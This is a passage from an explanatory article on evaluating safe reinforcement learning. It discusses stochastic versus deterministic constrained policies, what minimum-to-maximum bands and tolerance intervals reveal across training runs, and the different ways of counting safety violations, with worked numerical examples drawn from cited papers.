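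An agent that trains with this noise learns to put an extra 0.5 points into the battery to make up for the charge the noise wastes. Its noisy trips end at 55.0% on average, and more than 99% of them end inside the band. Without the noise, that extra charge stays in the battery, so every trip ends at 55.5% and violates the upper limit by 0.3 points.

The added term in the theorem's limit is proportional to the variance, so halving $\sigma$ divides it by four. The theorem limits how much worse the deterministic policy can be, but not how much better.

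The theorem's assumptions are also fairly restrictive. The final charge must be a smooth function of the actions for a given route, and the noise must be independent across steps and have a mean of zero. The theorem assumes this noise is added to a fixed sequence of intended actions, but a policy that monitors the battery would change its later actions after a noisy step. It also takes as given when the engine switches on and off.

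### The truck without its noise

Rownak and colleagues tested whether such failures occur in practice. Their network receives a list of weights for six costs, including fuel use and battery ageing, so one trained network can make many trade-offs. They trained their method and a PPO-based baseline ten times each, handling the battery constraint the same way in both. Over the last fifty training updates, with noise, the baseline met the constraint 99.9% of the time and their method 99.7%. They then tested each final network without randomness on 32 lists of weights.

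On a highway route used in training, the baseline finished inside the band for an average of 25.0 of the 32 lists, compared with 31.9 for the proposed method. Two of the ten baseline runs accounted for most of the baseline's failures. The truck finished below the band for 26 lists in one of those runs and 30 in the other, missing it by between 0.7 and 8.2 points. With noise, however, the baseline had met the constraint on this route more than 99.7% of the time.

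The methods differed more on a recorded route outside the training set, with 5.1 lists for the baseline and 26.7 for the new method. But that test changed the route as well as removing the noise, so the highway result is better evidence about the noise.

Curvature may not be the whole explanation. The truck's engine is either on or off. If a policy turns it on with 40% probability at every step, a deterministic version that always takes the more likely option never runs the engine, and the battery drains. This is the same problem as in the one-step example, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

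Training may also fail to correct the problem, because these methods adjust the penalty for missing the band based on the noisy trips. A failure that appears only without noise doesn't affect the penalty. In the researchers' earlier method, the penalty shrank towards zero once the noisy trips met the constraint, so they gave it a minimum value. The baseline's matching setup suggests that it had this minimum too. If so, the minimum doesn't fully solve the problem.

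### An earlier comparison on simulated robots

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had already reported an experiment in which a stochastic policy was safer than a deterministic one. The agents learned entirely from stored recordings. Each used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from a target return, a target cost and the recent states and actions. An earlier version of the design produced a single action, while this one produces a bell curve over possible actions and draws the action from it.

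The experiments used five tasks with simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run tasks, the robots had to go fast without crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, they had to follow a circle while staying in a region narrower than the circle. The cost budget was 10 per episode. The table shows the average cost over three seeds, with 20 episodes each, as a multiple of this budget.

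| Task | Stochastic policy | Deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| Car-Circle | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| Car-Run | 0.45 | 17.53 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Drone-Run | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| Average | 0.72 | 4.55 |

The stochastic policy stayed within the budget on every task, while the deterministic one exceeded it on four and was right at the limit on the fifth. Most of the difference in the averages comes from Car-Run. Without that task, the averages would be 0.79 for the stochastic policy and 1.30 for the deterministic one. The deterministic policy also earned slightly more reward on four of the tasks, so part of the difference may come from trading safety for reward.

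The Car-Run result corresponds to a cost of about 175 in episodes of at most 200 steps. If each step in violation adds 1 to the cost, the car was breaking a rule nearly all the time. It may have been driving just above the speed limit, much like the robot whose path ran 1 cm inside the hazard zone. Noise in the speed would then have brought the car under the limit on some steps.

Liu and colleagues conjecture a different explanation. An agent that learns from recordings can make wrong predictions about actions missing from them. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10, and the recordings contain only the first two. The agent learns that reward rises without any cost, so it predicts that the third action is also safe. A deterministic agent always takes that action, for an expected cost of 10, while an agent that chooses in proportion to reward takes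 it half the time, for an expected cost of 5.

Randomness limits the damage in this example because the agent doesn't know that the third action is dangerous. If the agent did know, a deterministic policy would always choose the second action and incur no cost, while any remaining randomness could still lead it to choose the third.

The experiment also seems to compare two separately trained networks, one stochastic and one deterministic, rather than one policy with and without its noise. It supports using a stochastic network in this design, but doesn't show how the trained stochastic network would perform if it always used the centre of its bell curve.

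### The case for deterministic policies

Many engineers would rather not deploy a random policy, even one that is optimal in theory. Montenegro and colleagues point out that practical applications often require deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. After an accident, an investigator can rerun a deterministic policy on the recorded inputs and get the same action. Doing this with a random policy also requires a record of the random numbers, and that record doesn't help an operator predict what the machine will do.

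The budget itself is also open to objection, because in the one-step example the agent takes the dangerous action in 40% of identical situations, and whoever is present on those occasions bears all the harm. If the safety rule prohibits certain actions instead of setting a budget, this kind of mixing has no advantage. A random choice then breaks the rule if any of its possible actions is prohibited, and among the permitted actions a deterministic policy can do as well as any other.

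When the rule is a budget, a deterministic policy can be much worse than a randomized one. In the one-step example, the best deterministic policy earns no reward for any budget below 1, while the best randomized policy earns as much reward as the budget allows.

Good deterministic policies can also be hard to find. Suppose an agent meets three opportunities in turn and can take or skip each, with a budget of 10. A has a reward of 12 and a cost of 6, while B and C each have a reward of 9 and a cost of 5. The best random policy takes A, which has the most reward per unit of cost, and uses the remaining 4 by taking B with probability 0.8. Its expected reward is $12 + 0.8 \times 9 = 19.2$, and it randomises in only one state, as expected from the linear program.

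If the agent always takes the more likely action, this policy becomes deterministic and the agent takes A and B, for a cost of 11, which is over the budget. The best deterministic policy skips A and takes B and C, for a reward of 18. Small adjustments to the random policy don't lead to this one, because the agent has to give up A, the opportunity that looked best.

With 30 opportunities, there are about a billion combinations. Choosing the best one is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Feinberg (2000) proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding the best deterministic policy is also NP-hard in discounted CMDPs. The linear program for random policies can be solved efficiently.

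Approximate solutions are easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Jeremy McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that efficiently finds nearly optimal deterministic policies when the model is known and has finitely many states.

Learning from experience is harder. According to Montenegro and colleagues, the guarantee for one method that learns a deterministic policy directly requires a number of trial episodes proportional to $1/\epsilon^{18}$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Halving the error would multiply that number by about 262,000. The guarantee for their own method, which trains with noise and then removes it, requires between $1/\epsilon^{6}$ and $1/\epsilon^{8}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. These are worst-case guarantees under different assumptions, so the difference in practice could be much smaller.

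### Which version to report

The main result should describe the policy as its users will run it. If the policy will sample its actions at random, the test should sample them the same way, even though this can make the cost vary more between episodes.

A paper should report results both with and without randomness when they differ. For the truck, the baseline looked slightly more reliable than the new method in the noisy training results, but the deterministic results reverse that order. Reporting both also warns anyone who later wants to make a random policy deterministic that the change can affect its safety. The paper should state the size of the noise and how the researchers removed it, since the mean action and the most likely action can differ.

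Researchers can also track both versions during training. Montenegro and colleagues give the deterministic versions of their agents separate names and plot the return and cost of the deterministic policies as training proceeds. This can reveal a gap between the two versions while researchers can still reduce the noise or tighten the budget.

Return and cost also have to come from the same version of the policy. With a budget of 0.6 in the one-step example, a researcher could mistakenly combine the cost of 0.6 from training with the reward of 1 from a deterministic test. The reported agent would then appear to earn the full reward within its budget, which no policy can do in this example.

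## What a minimum-to-maximum range shows

A band from the lowest run to the highest is easy to compute and always includes the worst run, which other common bands can leave out. However, its width depends heavily on the number of runs, and each edge usually combines results from different agents.

### Building a band from a table

Suppose five runs have these average returns at five checkpoints:

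| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −40 | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| B | −90 | 20 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| C | −60 | 50 | 75 | 85 | 60 |
| D | −80 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 90 |
| E | −70 | 30 | 65 | 90 | 85 |
| **Lowest** | −100 | −40 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| **Highest** | −60 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| **Mean** | −80 | 14 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

To draw the band, a researcher joins the lowest value at each checkpoint with one line and the highest with another, then shades the area between them. The lower edge comes from run A at the first two checkpoints, then from D, B and C in turn. It averages −6 over the five checkpoints, while the lowest average of any single run is 17, for run A.

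Changes in the lower edge can also be misleading. Between checkpoints 3 and 4, the lower edge drops by only 10 points, but run B drops by 50. The edge then rises from 20 to 60 at checkpoint 5, even though run C gets worse, falling from 85 to 60.

The band doesn't show how many runs are near its edges. At checkpoint 4, it reaches down to 20 because of run B alone, and the other four returns are between 75 and 90. The mean line adds some information here. If the lowest value is $L$, the highest $H$ and the mean $M$, the share of runs at the lower edge can be at most

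$$\frac{H-M}{H-L} = \frac{90-70}{90-20} \approx 29\%,$$

because with more runs at 20, the others would need returns above 90 to bring the mean up to 70. For violation counts, where the upper edge is the bad one, the corresponding limit is $(M-L)/(H-L)$.

Even with this limit, very different results can produce the same plot. Suppose 30 policies have a mean of 100 falls, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 300. Ten policies might fall 300 times each while the other 20 never fall. The plot would look the same if one policy fell 300 times, another never fell, and the remaining 28 fell about 96 times each.

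*Automata Learning meets Shielding* reports a wide minimum-to-maximum range for safety violations in its largest zigzag gridworld. Tappler and colleagues suggest that some of the learned models may have missed information relevant to safety, and they leave the question to future work. The range alone doesn't show whether one model in 30 was bad or ten were.

A narrow band is much more informative than a wide one because it means that every run was close to the mean. In another set of gridworlds, called slippery shortcuts, the lowest and highest results were very close to the mean, with or without a shield, so none of the 30 agents can have done much worse than average.

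The band can also help explain a gradual rise in the mean. In the fourth-smallest zigzag gridworld, the shielded agents took about 3,000 episodes to get from their first successes to an average return above 0, while the unshielded agents took about 1,000. A narrow band during this period would mean that every shielded agent was improving gradually. But Tappler and colleagues found more variation among the shielded agents, so it seems more likely that different runs learned the route at different times.

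### More runs, wider bands

Adding a run can widen the range or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. To find the expected width, consider any value $x$ on the vertical axis. It lies inside the range unless all $n$ runs are above it or all are below it. If $F(x)$ is the probability that a run scores at most $x$, the expected width is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{width}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[\,1 - F(x)^n - (1-F(x))^n\right] dx .$$

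L. H. C. Tippett calculated the average width of a minimum-to-maximum range for samples from a normal distribution in *On the Extreme Individuals and the Range of Samples Taken from a Normal Population* (1925). It is 2.33 standard deviations for five runs, 3.08 for ten and 4.09 for 30, so a band from 30 runs is about 75% wider on average than a band from five runs of the same algorithm on the same task. The average width continues to grow, but more slowly, and is about 6.5 standard deviations for 1,000 runs.

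To compare the spread of 30 runs with that of five, a researcher can repeatedly pick five of the 30 at random and average the ranges of these smaller sets.

Testing each run on only a few episodes also widens the range, because each run's score then depends more on chance. Suppose the true standard deviation between runs is 20 and the standard deviation between episodes is 60. If researchers test each run on ten episodes, the observed scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 60^2/10} \approx 28$, and the expected range for 30 runs is about 113. With 1,000 episodes per run, the expected range is about 82.

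Tippett's figures can be useless when a few runs fail outright. In the earlier example, where most runs return 90 ± 2 and one in twenty returns −110, the range over ten runs is about 6 in the 60% of experiments without a failure and about 200 in the others. The expected range is about 85, which is far from the range in any one experiment.

### Where the next run will fall

Someone who trains one more agent may want to know whether its result will fall inside the band. Suppose there are 30 runs in the plot and one new run. Before anyone sees the results, each of the 31 runs is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new run has a 1 in 31 chance of falling below the other 30. By the same argument, it has a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding them all. The chance that it falls inside is

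$$1 - \frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

or 94% for $n = 30$. This doesn't require a bell curve, but the runs must be independent and use the same procedure. The formula also assumes that no two runs have exactly the same result. Ties can only increase the chance if a result on the edge counts as inside. The formula can fail if researchers tuned the algorithm's settings on the same 30 runs, because those runs will tend to look better than new ones.

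The 94% applies to a single checkpoint, and a new run is less likely to stay inside the band at all 30 checkpoints. If every run kept its rank throughout training, the chance would still be 94%. If the ranks were reshuffled at random at each checkpoint, it would be $(29/31)^{30} \approx 14\%$. Most real experiments probably fall between these two cases.

### How much of the distribution the range covers

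The 94% is also an average over possible experiments. The range from one set of 30 runs may cover 98% of all possible runs, while the range from another set covers only 85%. A *tolerance interval* accounts for this uncertainty because it contains at least a stated share of all runs with a stated confidence.

To find the confidence for a range, give each run a position between 0 and 1 according to the share of all possible runs that it beats. On this scale, the $n$ runs are random points that divide the line into $n+1$ gaps. The range leaves out the lowest and the highest gap. Since all the gaps follow the same distribution, these two have the same combined length, statistically speaking, as the top two gaps. The top two gaps add up to less than $1-b$ exactly when at least two runs lie above $b$. The confidence that the range covers more than a share $b$ of all runs is therefore

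$$1 - b^n - n\,b^{n-1}(1-b) = 1 - n\,b^{n-1} + (n-1)\,b^n .$$

S. S. Wilks worked out how many runs are needed for intervals of this kind in *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits* (1941). The table shows the results for $b = 0.9$, along with the other quantities discussed so far. The width is calculated for a bell curve, and the last column is calculated for a 5% failure rate across all runs.

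| Runs | Expected width in standard deviations | Chance that a new run falls inside | Confidence of covering 90% of runs | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.33 | 67% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 82% | 26% | 40% |
| 30 | 4.09 | 94% | 82% | 79% |
| 50 | 4.50 | 96% | 97% | 92% |

It takes 46 runs to be more than 95% confident that the minimum-to-maximum range covers at least 90% of the distribution of results. A range from five runs is almost useless as a tolerance interval for such a large share.

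Safety researchers often care only about the worst end of the range. With $n$ runs in an experiment, the confidence that no more than 10% of all runs would be worse than the worst one observed is $1 - 0.9^n$, or 96% for 30 runs. Lowering that limit to 5% of runs takes 59 runs for 95% confidence, which is also the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when 5% of runs fail.

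Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for showing how much agents differ. They plotted intervals covering 90% and 70% of agents, with 95% confidence, for 50 runs of DQN on Mountain Car. One way to get such an interval without assuming a bell curve is to start with the full range and leave out runs at its ends as long as the confidence stays at 95% or more. For 90% of agents, the interval has to extend from the lowest of the 50 runs to the highest, because leaving out one run would reduce the confidence to 89%. For 70%, it can leave out the four lowest and the four highest.

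Patterson and colleagues calculated their intervals separately at each time step, so each edge of a tolerance band, like each edge of a range band, can come from different runs at different steps.

### Five bands from the same ten runs

Plots with a shaded area around a line can look similar but show quite different things. Suppose ten runs in a gridworld where returns cannot exceed 100 end with returns of 40, 84, 86, 87, 88, 89, 90, 91, 92 and 93. The returns have a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 15.7.

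| Band | Interval | As researchers add runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± one standard error | 79 to 89 | Shrinks towards the mean |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 73 to 95 | Shrinks towards the mean |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 68 to 100 | Settles at a fixed width |
| Range | 40 to 93 | Widens or stays the same |
| Tolerance interval for 90% of runs, assuming a bell curve | 39 to 129 | Settles at a fixed width |

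The first three bands leave out the failed run. Even as an interval for the mean, the standard-error band is less reliable than the 95% interval, though it looks the most impressive because it is so narrow. With ten results from a bell curve, the standard-error band contains the true mean in about 66% of experiments. Patterson and colleagues give 50%, which appears to be a mistake.

The tolerance interval extends 2.84 standard deviations on either side of the mean, a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. Its upper limit of 129 is impossible in this gridworld, a clear sign that the results don't follow a bell curve. Without assuming a bell curve, ten runs are too few for a 90% tolerance interval at 95% confidence. At that confidence, the range of ten runs covers only about 60% of all possible runs.

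### For and against the range in safety work

The best reason to show the range is that it includes the worst run actually observed. A training procedure that once produced a dangerous agent may do so again, and the range still shows that result however many good runs are added. In a confidence interval, one bad run among hundreds may be invisible. The range also gives someone who will train a single agent a simple estimate of the risk, since after 30 comparable runs, the next one has a 1 in 31 chance of being the worst so far.

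A standard deviation can leave out much of how results vary between runs. In one batch of ten runs of Daneshmand and colleagues' modified version of Recovery RL on Go1, the robot fell an average of 2,132 times per run, with a standard deviation of 2,164. A band of one standard deviation around the mean would extend from −32 to 4,296 falls, but the actual range was 523 to 6,916. The worst run accounted for about a third of all the falls, and the other nine averaged about 1,600.

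The main objection to the range is that one run can determine most of its width. Removing the failed run from the ten-run example would shrink the range from 53 points to 9. But it would also shrink the standard deviation from 15.7 to 2.9, so using the standard deviation instead hardly helps with only ten runs. It helps more in a large experiment. If one run in 100 failed in the same way, the standard deviation would be about 5.7, while the range would still extend down to 40.

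A single extreme run may also result from a software fault or a recording error. The range doesn't show whether the run was a real failure, so researchers should examine the worst run before drawing conclusions from it.

The extremes can also change considerably when someone repeats an experiment. Daneshmand and colleagues ran their method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, in two batches of ten runs with the same settings. The average number of falls was 15.3 in one batch and 33 in the other, with standard deviations nearly as large as the averages. They describe total falls as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs have far more than the rest. With a distribution like this, the highest count in ten runs is a poor predictor of the highest count in the next ten.

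A range from a small experiment can also make an unreliable method look safe, because the band is reassuringly narrow if no run happened to fail. A researcher who then goes from five runs to 30 may end up with a much wider band, although the algorithm hasn't changed. For this reason, a range should never appear without the number of runs. (Whether two methods' bands overlap is also weak evidence about which method is better.)

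### What smoothing does to the edges

Daneshmand and colleagues plot the average return and the running total of falls over ten runs for most methods, with a band from the lowest run to the highest. They smooth the curves with a moving average for display, which makes the plots easier to read but can hide the brief failures that a range is supposed to show.

The effect depends on whether researchers smooth the individual runs or the finished edges. In the table at the start of this section, the range at checkpoint 4 is 20 to 90. Averaging each edge over checkpoints 3 to 5 gives

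$$\frac{30+20+60}{3} \approx 37 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{75+90+90}{3} = 85 .$$

If the researcher first averages each run over these checkpoints, run B has the lowest average, $(70+20+80)/3 \approx 57$, and run E has the highest, 80. The same data can produce a band 70, 48 or 23 points wide. In the narrowest band, run B's sudden failure appears only as an average return of 57.

Smoothing each run before taking the minimum and maximum never gives a wider band than smoothing the band's edges afterward. At each checkpoint, every run is at or above the lower edge, so a run's average over several checkpoints is at or above the lower edge's average over the same checkpoints. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the upper edge. The mean line is the same either way, so readers can't use it to tell which method a researcher used. Daneshmand and colleagues' caption doesn't give the order of the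 steps or the length of the moving average.

Running totals behave slightly differently because they never decrease. The upper edge of the range can still switch from one run to another, but only when one run's total overtakes the other's. Without smoothing, the edge ends at the actual total of the run with the most falls. A moving average over the most recent points would make that total look too low. If a robot falls ten times between each checkpoint and the next, a trailing average over five checkpoints shows 20 falls too few.

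The same paper reports means with standard deviations in its tables and interquartile means with bootstrap confidence intervals in several other plots. The same ten runs can look far more consistent in those plots than in the learning curves, so readers have to check each caption to see which measure it uses.

### Drawing every run

The simplest alternative is to draw every run as a thin line. Patterson and colleagues did this for 30 agents in a small maze, with a thick line for the mean. A reader can see how many agents failed, whether they recovered, and whether bad results at consecutive checkpoints came from the same agent. The plot becomes hard to read when several methods share axes, but separate panels usually solve this.

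A band between two percentiles, such as the 10th and the 90th, is tidier and doesn't keep growing as researchers add runs. With 30 runs, it leaves out roughly the three lowest and the three highest, so if 5% of runs fail, the failures will usually be outside the band. With very few runs, a percentile can be far from any return that a run actually had. At checkpoint 4 in the table, a common method puts the 10th percentile at 42, but the two lowest returns were 20 (run B) and 75.

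Researchers in other fields have tried to rank whole curves instead of separate points. *Visualization tools for uncertainty and sensitivity analyses on thermal-hydraulic transients* (2014) describes band depth, a measure that López-Pintado and Romo introduced. Each pair of curves has an area between them, and a curve's band depth is the share of these areas that contain it from beginning to end. The curve with the greatest depth is the most central, so it can replace a mean line that doesn't correspond to any agent.

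Band depth works less well for curves that cross often. The five runs in the table form ten pairs, and each run belongs to four of them. Every run is the lowest or highest at some checkpoint, so no other pair can contain it throughout. All five runs therefore have the same depth, 4/10, or 0.4. A modified version, which measures the share of time a curve spends inside each area, can distinguish such curves.

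### Measuring the worst runs without relying on one

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed numbers for several kinds of variation that a single band mixes together or hides. For each kind, they measure both the ordinary spread and the worst cases:

| What varies | Ordinary spread | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance over time within a run | Interquartile range of the changes between checkpoints | Average of the largest sudden drops, and of the largest declines from an earlier peak |
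| Results of different runs | Interquartile range across runs | Average of the worst runs |
| Episodes played by one fixed policy | Interquartile range across episodes | Average of the worst episodes |

The *interquartile range* is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Chan and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation because results are often far from a bell curve. They also reject confidence intervals as a measure of spread.

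The interquartile range can't show rare failures. In the ten-run example, it is 4.5 points with the failed run and 4 without it. Chan and colleagues therefore combine it with the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst share $\alpha$ of results:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le q_\alpha\right],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of results do not exceed. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the CVaR of the ten runs is the average of the two worst, $(40+84)/2 = 62$. For falls or costs, where high numbers are bad, the average would cover the highest results instead.

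As researchers add runs, CVaR (here, the average of the worst 10% of runs) approaches a fixed value, while the lowest run tends to keep falling. If results follow a bell curve, CVaR approaches 1.76 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest run averages 2.0 standard deviations below the mean with 30 runs and 3.2 with 1,000. CVaR loses this advantage in small experiments, because the worst 10% of ten runs is just the lowest run.

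Measures taken within each run capture changes that a range band can hide. Run B's return fell 50 points from its peak, from 70 to 20, while the band's lower edge fell by only 10. Such declines matter to someone who keeps training an agent that already works. To compare declines from a peak, runs must be tested on the same schedule, because more frequent testing can reveal higher peaks and deeper drops.

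Chan and colleagues also recommend smoothing each run before measuring the spread between runs. They remove rapid changes from this measure because they report them separately. But a paper that smooths a range band only for display may leave no record of those changes.

They applied their measures to five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per algorithm and task. During training, SAC and another algorithm, TD3, had similar median performance, but SAC ranked better on every reliability measure. Both did relatively poorly on the measures for fixed policies after training. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had better median performance than IQN, but IQN scored better on many reliability measures. That comparison used only five runs per game, so the worst 20% of runs would be a single run.

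*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses several of these measures for agents that defend computer networks. It measures variation between runs with the interquartile range at each evaluation step, and risk after training with the CVaR over episodes of fixed policies. Together they could still miss a rare training failure. If one run in ten produces a bad agent, the interquartile range may barely change, and the CVaR will reveal the problem only if that agent is among the policies tested.

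## Counting safety violations

Researchers can count safety violations in several ways, and the choice can change how policies rank. Return can't replace these counts, because policies with the same return can have very different numbers of violations. A count of zero doesn't prove that a policy is safe, especially if it comes from only a few training runs.

### Different counts of the same behaviour

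Suppose researchers test three robots for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, and the environment assigns a cost of 1 to every step in which a robot touches a vase. The first robot touches a vase once in every episode. The second touches vases ten separate times in each of 100 episodes. The third is stuck against a vase for the whole of 10 episodes and touches none in the rest.

| Measure | One touch in every episode | Ten touches in 1 episode of 10 | Stuck in 1 episode of 100 |
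|---|---|---|---|
| Total unsafe steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe steps per episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Share of episodes with a violation | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Most unsafe steps in one episode | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Longest unsafe stretch, in steps | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The three robots have the same total, average per episode and cost per step. The robot that gets stuck has the smallest share of episodes with a violation, but by far the worst single episode. If the first touch breaks the vase, the share of episodes with a violation is probably the most useful measure. If damage builds up during contact, as with a hot tool, the longest stretch of contact matters more.

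The total also depends on how long the researchers keep counting, which makes it a poor way to compare training runs of different lengths. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide it by the number of steps to get the *cost rate*:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost over all of training}}{\text{total number of training steps}} .$$

They count everything the agent does while learning, not just its behaviour in separate tests. Their experiments use OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in cluttered surroundings. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, so the average training episode meets the budget if the cost rate is at most 0.025. At that rate, the simpler robots, which trained for 10 million steps, could still take 250,000 unsafe ones.

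Ray and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a long run can hide harm from early in training. Suppose an agent has 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.1 after a million steps, but falls to 0.025 after 4 million and 0.01 after 10 million. The agent would meet the limit only because training continued. They also note that a run with widely varying costs can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the steady run is clearly preferable.

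None of these three measures records whether unsafe steps come one after another. Eckel and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* for this purpose. If $L$ is the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in an episode of $T$ steps, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L}{T}\right].$$

In one of their examples, two trajectories have a similar total cost, but the longest unsafe stretch is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. They also describe an agent that had long unsafe stretches during training, although its final policy had a low cost.

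The new measure is still an average over episodes. For the three robots in the table, it is 0.01, 0.001 and 0.01, so the robot that touches a vase once per episode gets the same value as the one that occasionally gets stuck for 100 steps. Reporting the single longest stretch as well would show the difference. The measure is also sensitive to brief interruptions, because one safe step in the middle of a 100-step stretch roughly halves $L$.

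### How bad each violation is

Most of these measures treat all unsafe steps as equally bad. In Safety Gym, the default cost is 0 for a safe step and 1 for an unsafe one, however hard the robot hits an obstacle. Ray and colleagues also combine all the safety rules into one signal, so a robot that touches a vase while standing in a hazard zone gets a cost of 1, not 2. This makes results easy to compare across tasks, but a robot that brushes against many objects can look worse than one that rams a few.

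Counting steps also makes the cost depend on the length of a time step. If the programmers halve it, a robot that stands in a hazard zone for two seconds incurs twice the cost.

Severity can be hard to express as one number. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on robots that press on things, for example to polish a surface or massage a person. It describes limits on the size of the force, on how fast it changes and on its impulse, which is force multiplied by time. Suppose a robot must not press on a cable with more than 5 newtons. A blow of 20 newtons for 0.05 seconds exceeds the limit and has an impulse of 1 newton-second, while pressing with 4 newtons for 10 seconds stays within the limit but has an impulse of 40 newton-seconds. Either could damage the cable, depending on what it is made of. Zhang and colleagues call for standard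 measures of force and violations.

The *largest violation* is the furthest a policy goes beyond a limit at any moment, such as 15 newtons for the blow to the cable. It is useful when one extreme event could destroy the machine or injure someone. However, it depends on a single moment and tends to grow as researchers test more episodes, just as a minimum-to-maximum range widens with more runs.

### When a violation ends the episode

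In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, falling into a pit ends the episode, so an agent can fall at most once per episode. The number of falls in 1,000 evaluation episodes therefore equals the number of episodes with a fall. For example, 50 falls would mean that the agent fell in 5% of those episodes.

When a violation ends the episode, the count is capped at one per episode and doesn't show how many more violations would have followed. Suppose one agent slips into a pit once in 200 steps, while another heads straight for the nearest pit and reaches it in 10. If every fall ends the episode, each agent has one fall per episode. If the agents returned to the start after each fall and kept going for a total of 200 steps, the first would still have one fall and the second would have 20.

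A cap also changes what a cost budget means. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, the total cost is always 0 or 1, so every policy meets a budget of 25. The expected cost is then equal to the probability of a fall:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = 0 \times P(\text{no fall}) + 1 \times P(\text{fall}) = P(\text{fall}) .$$

A budget of 0.01 would therefore limit falls to 1% of episodes. In this special case, limiting the average cost is the same as limiting how often violations occur.

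Researchers can still divide the number of falls by the number of steps, but this tends to favour agents that take longer routes. If two agents each fall in 10% of episodes, and their episodes last 20 and 60 steps on average, they have 5 and 1.7 falls per 1,000 steps, respectively. Falls per episode are more useful for a delivery robot, whose job is to complete trips, while falls per step suit a robot that patrols a building all day.

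The longest unsafe stretch is useless here, because it can't be longer than one step.

### Why return can't stand in for violations

In the gridworlds of *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, the goal is worth 100 points, a pit −100 and each step −0.5. Suppose a risky policy reaches the goal in 20 steps in 95% of episodes and falls on step 10 in the other 5%. Its average return is

$$0.95 \times (100 - 10) + 0.05 \times (-100 - 5) = 80.25 .$$

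A cautious policy that always reaches the goal in 40 steps never falls and has a return of $100 - 20 = 80$. The risky policy falls about 50 times in 1,000 episodes, but its return is slightly higher, so someone choosing by return alone would pick it.

Return does limit how often an agent can fall. If no route to the goal takes fewer than 20 steps, a successful episode returns at most 90, and a fall returns at most −100.5. An agent with an average return of 80 can therefore fall in at most

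$$\frac{90-80}{90+100.5} \approx 5.2\%$$

of its episodes. For an average return of 0, the limit is 47%. So a high return rules out very frequent falls, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that never falls from one that falls 50 times in 1,000 episodes. The limit is even weaker in gridworlds with intermediate goals, which the design allows for. Each is worth 20 points, and an agent that collects them before falling keeps the points.

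A larger penalty would separate these two policies but not solve the problem. If the penalty for a fall were 1,000 points, the risky policy would average about 35, the same as a policy that takes 130 steps to reach the goal and never falls. VentureBeat (2019) quotes a similar example from OpenAI, in which a car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car may not avoid collisions as long as it can still complete its trips.

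Ray and colleagues argue that designers can't calculate in advance which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They therefore recommend measuring reward and cost separately. Their results from 18 Safety Gym environments show how misleading return alone would be. The table gives averages over three seeds per environment, scaled so that plain PPO scores 1. PPO and TRPO ignore costs, while CPO was designed to respect cost limits.

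| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The algorithm with the highest return also exceeded the budget by the most. Ranking the five algorithms by return gives almost the same order as ranking them from least safe to safest. Ray and colleagues instead rank every agent that exceeds its cost limit below every agent that stays within it, and compare return and cost rate only among agents that stay within it.

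The last two columns also measure different things. The Lagrangian methods' final policies exceeded the budget by only about 2% of the amount that PPO's did, but the methods' cost rates over all of training were still about a quarter of PPO's.

### Averages that hide a breach

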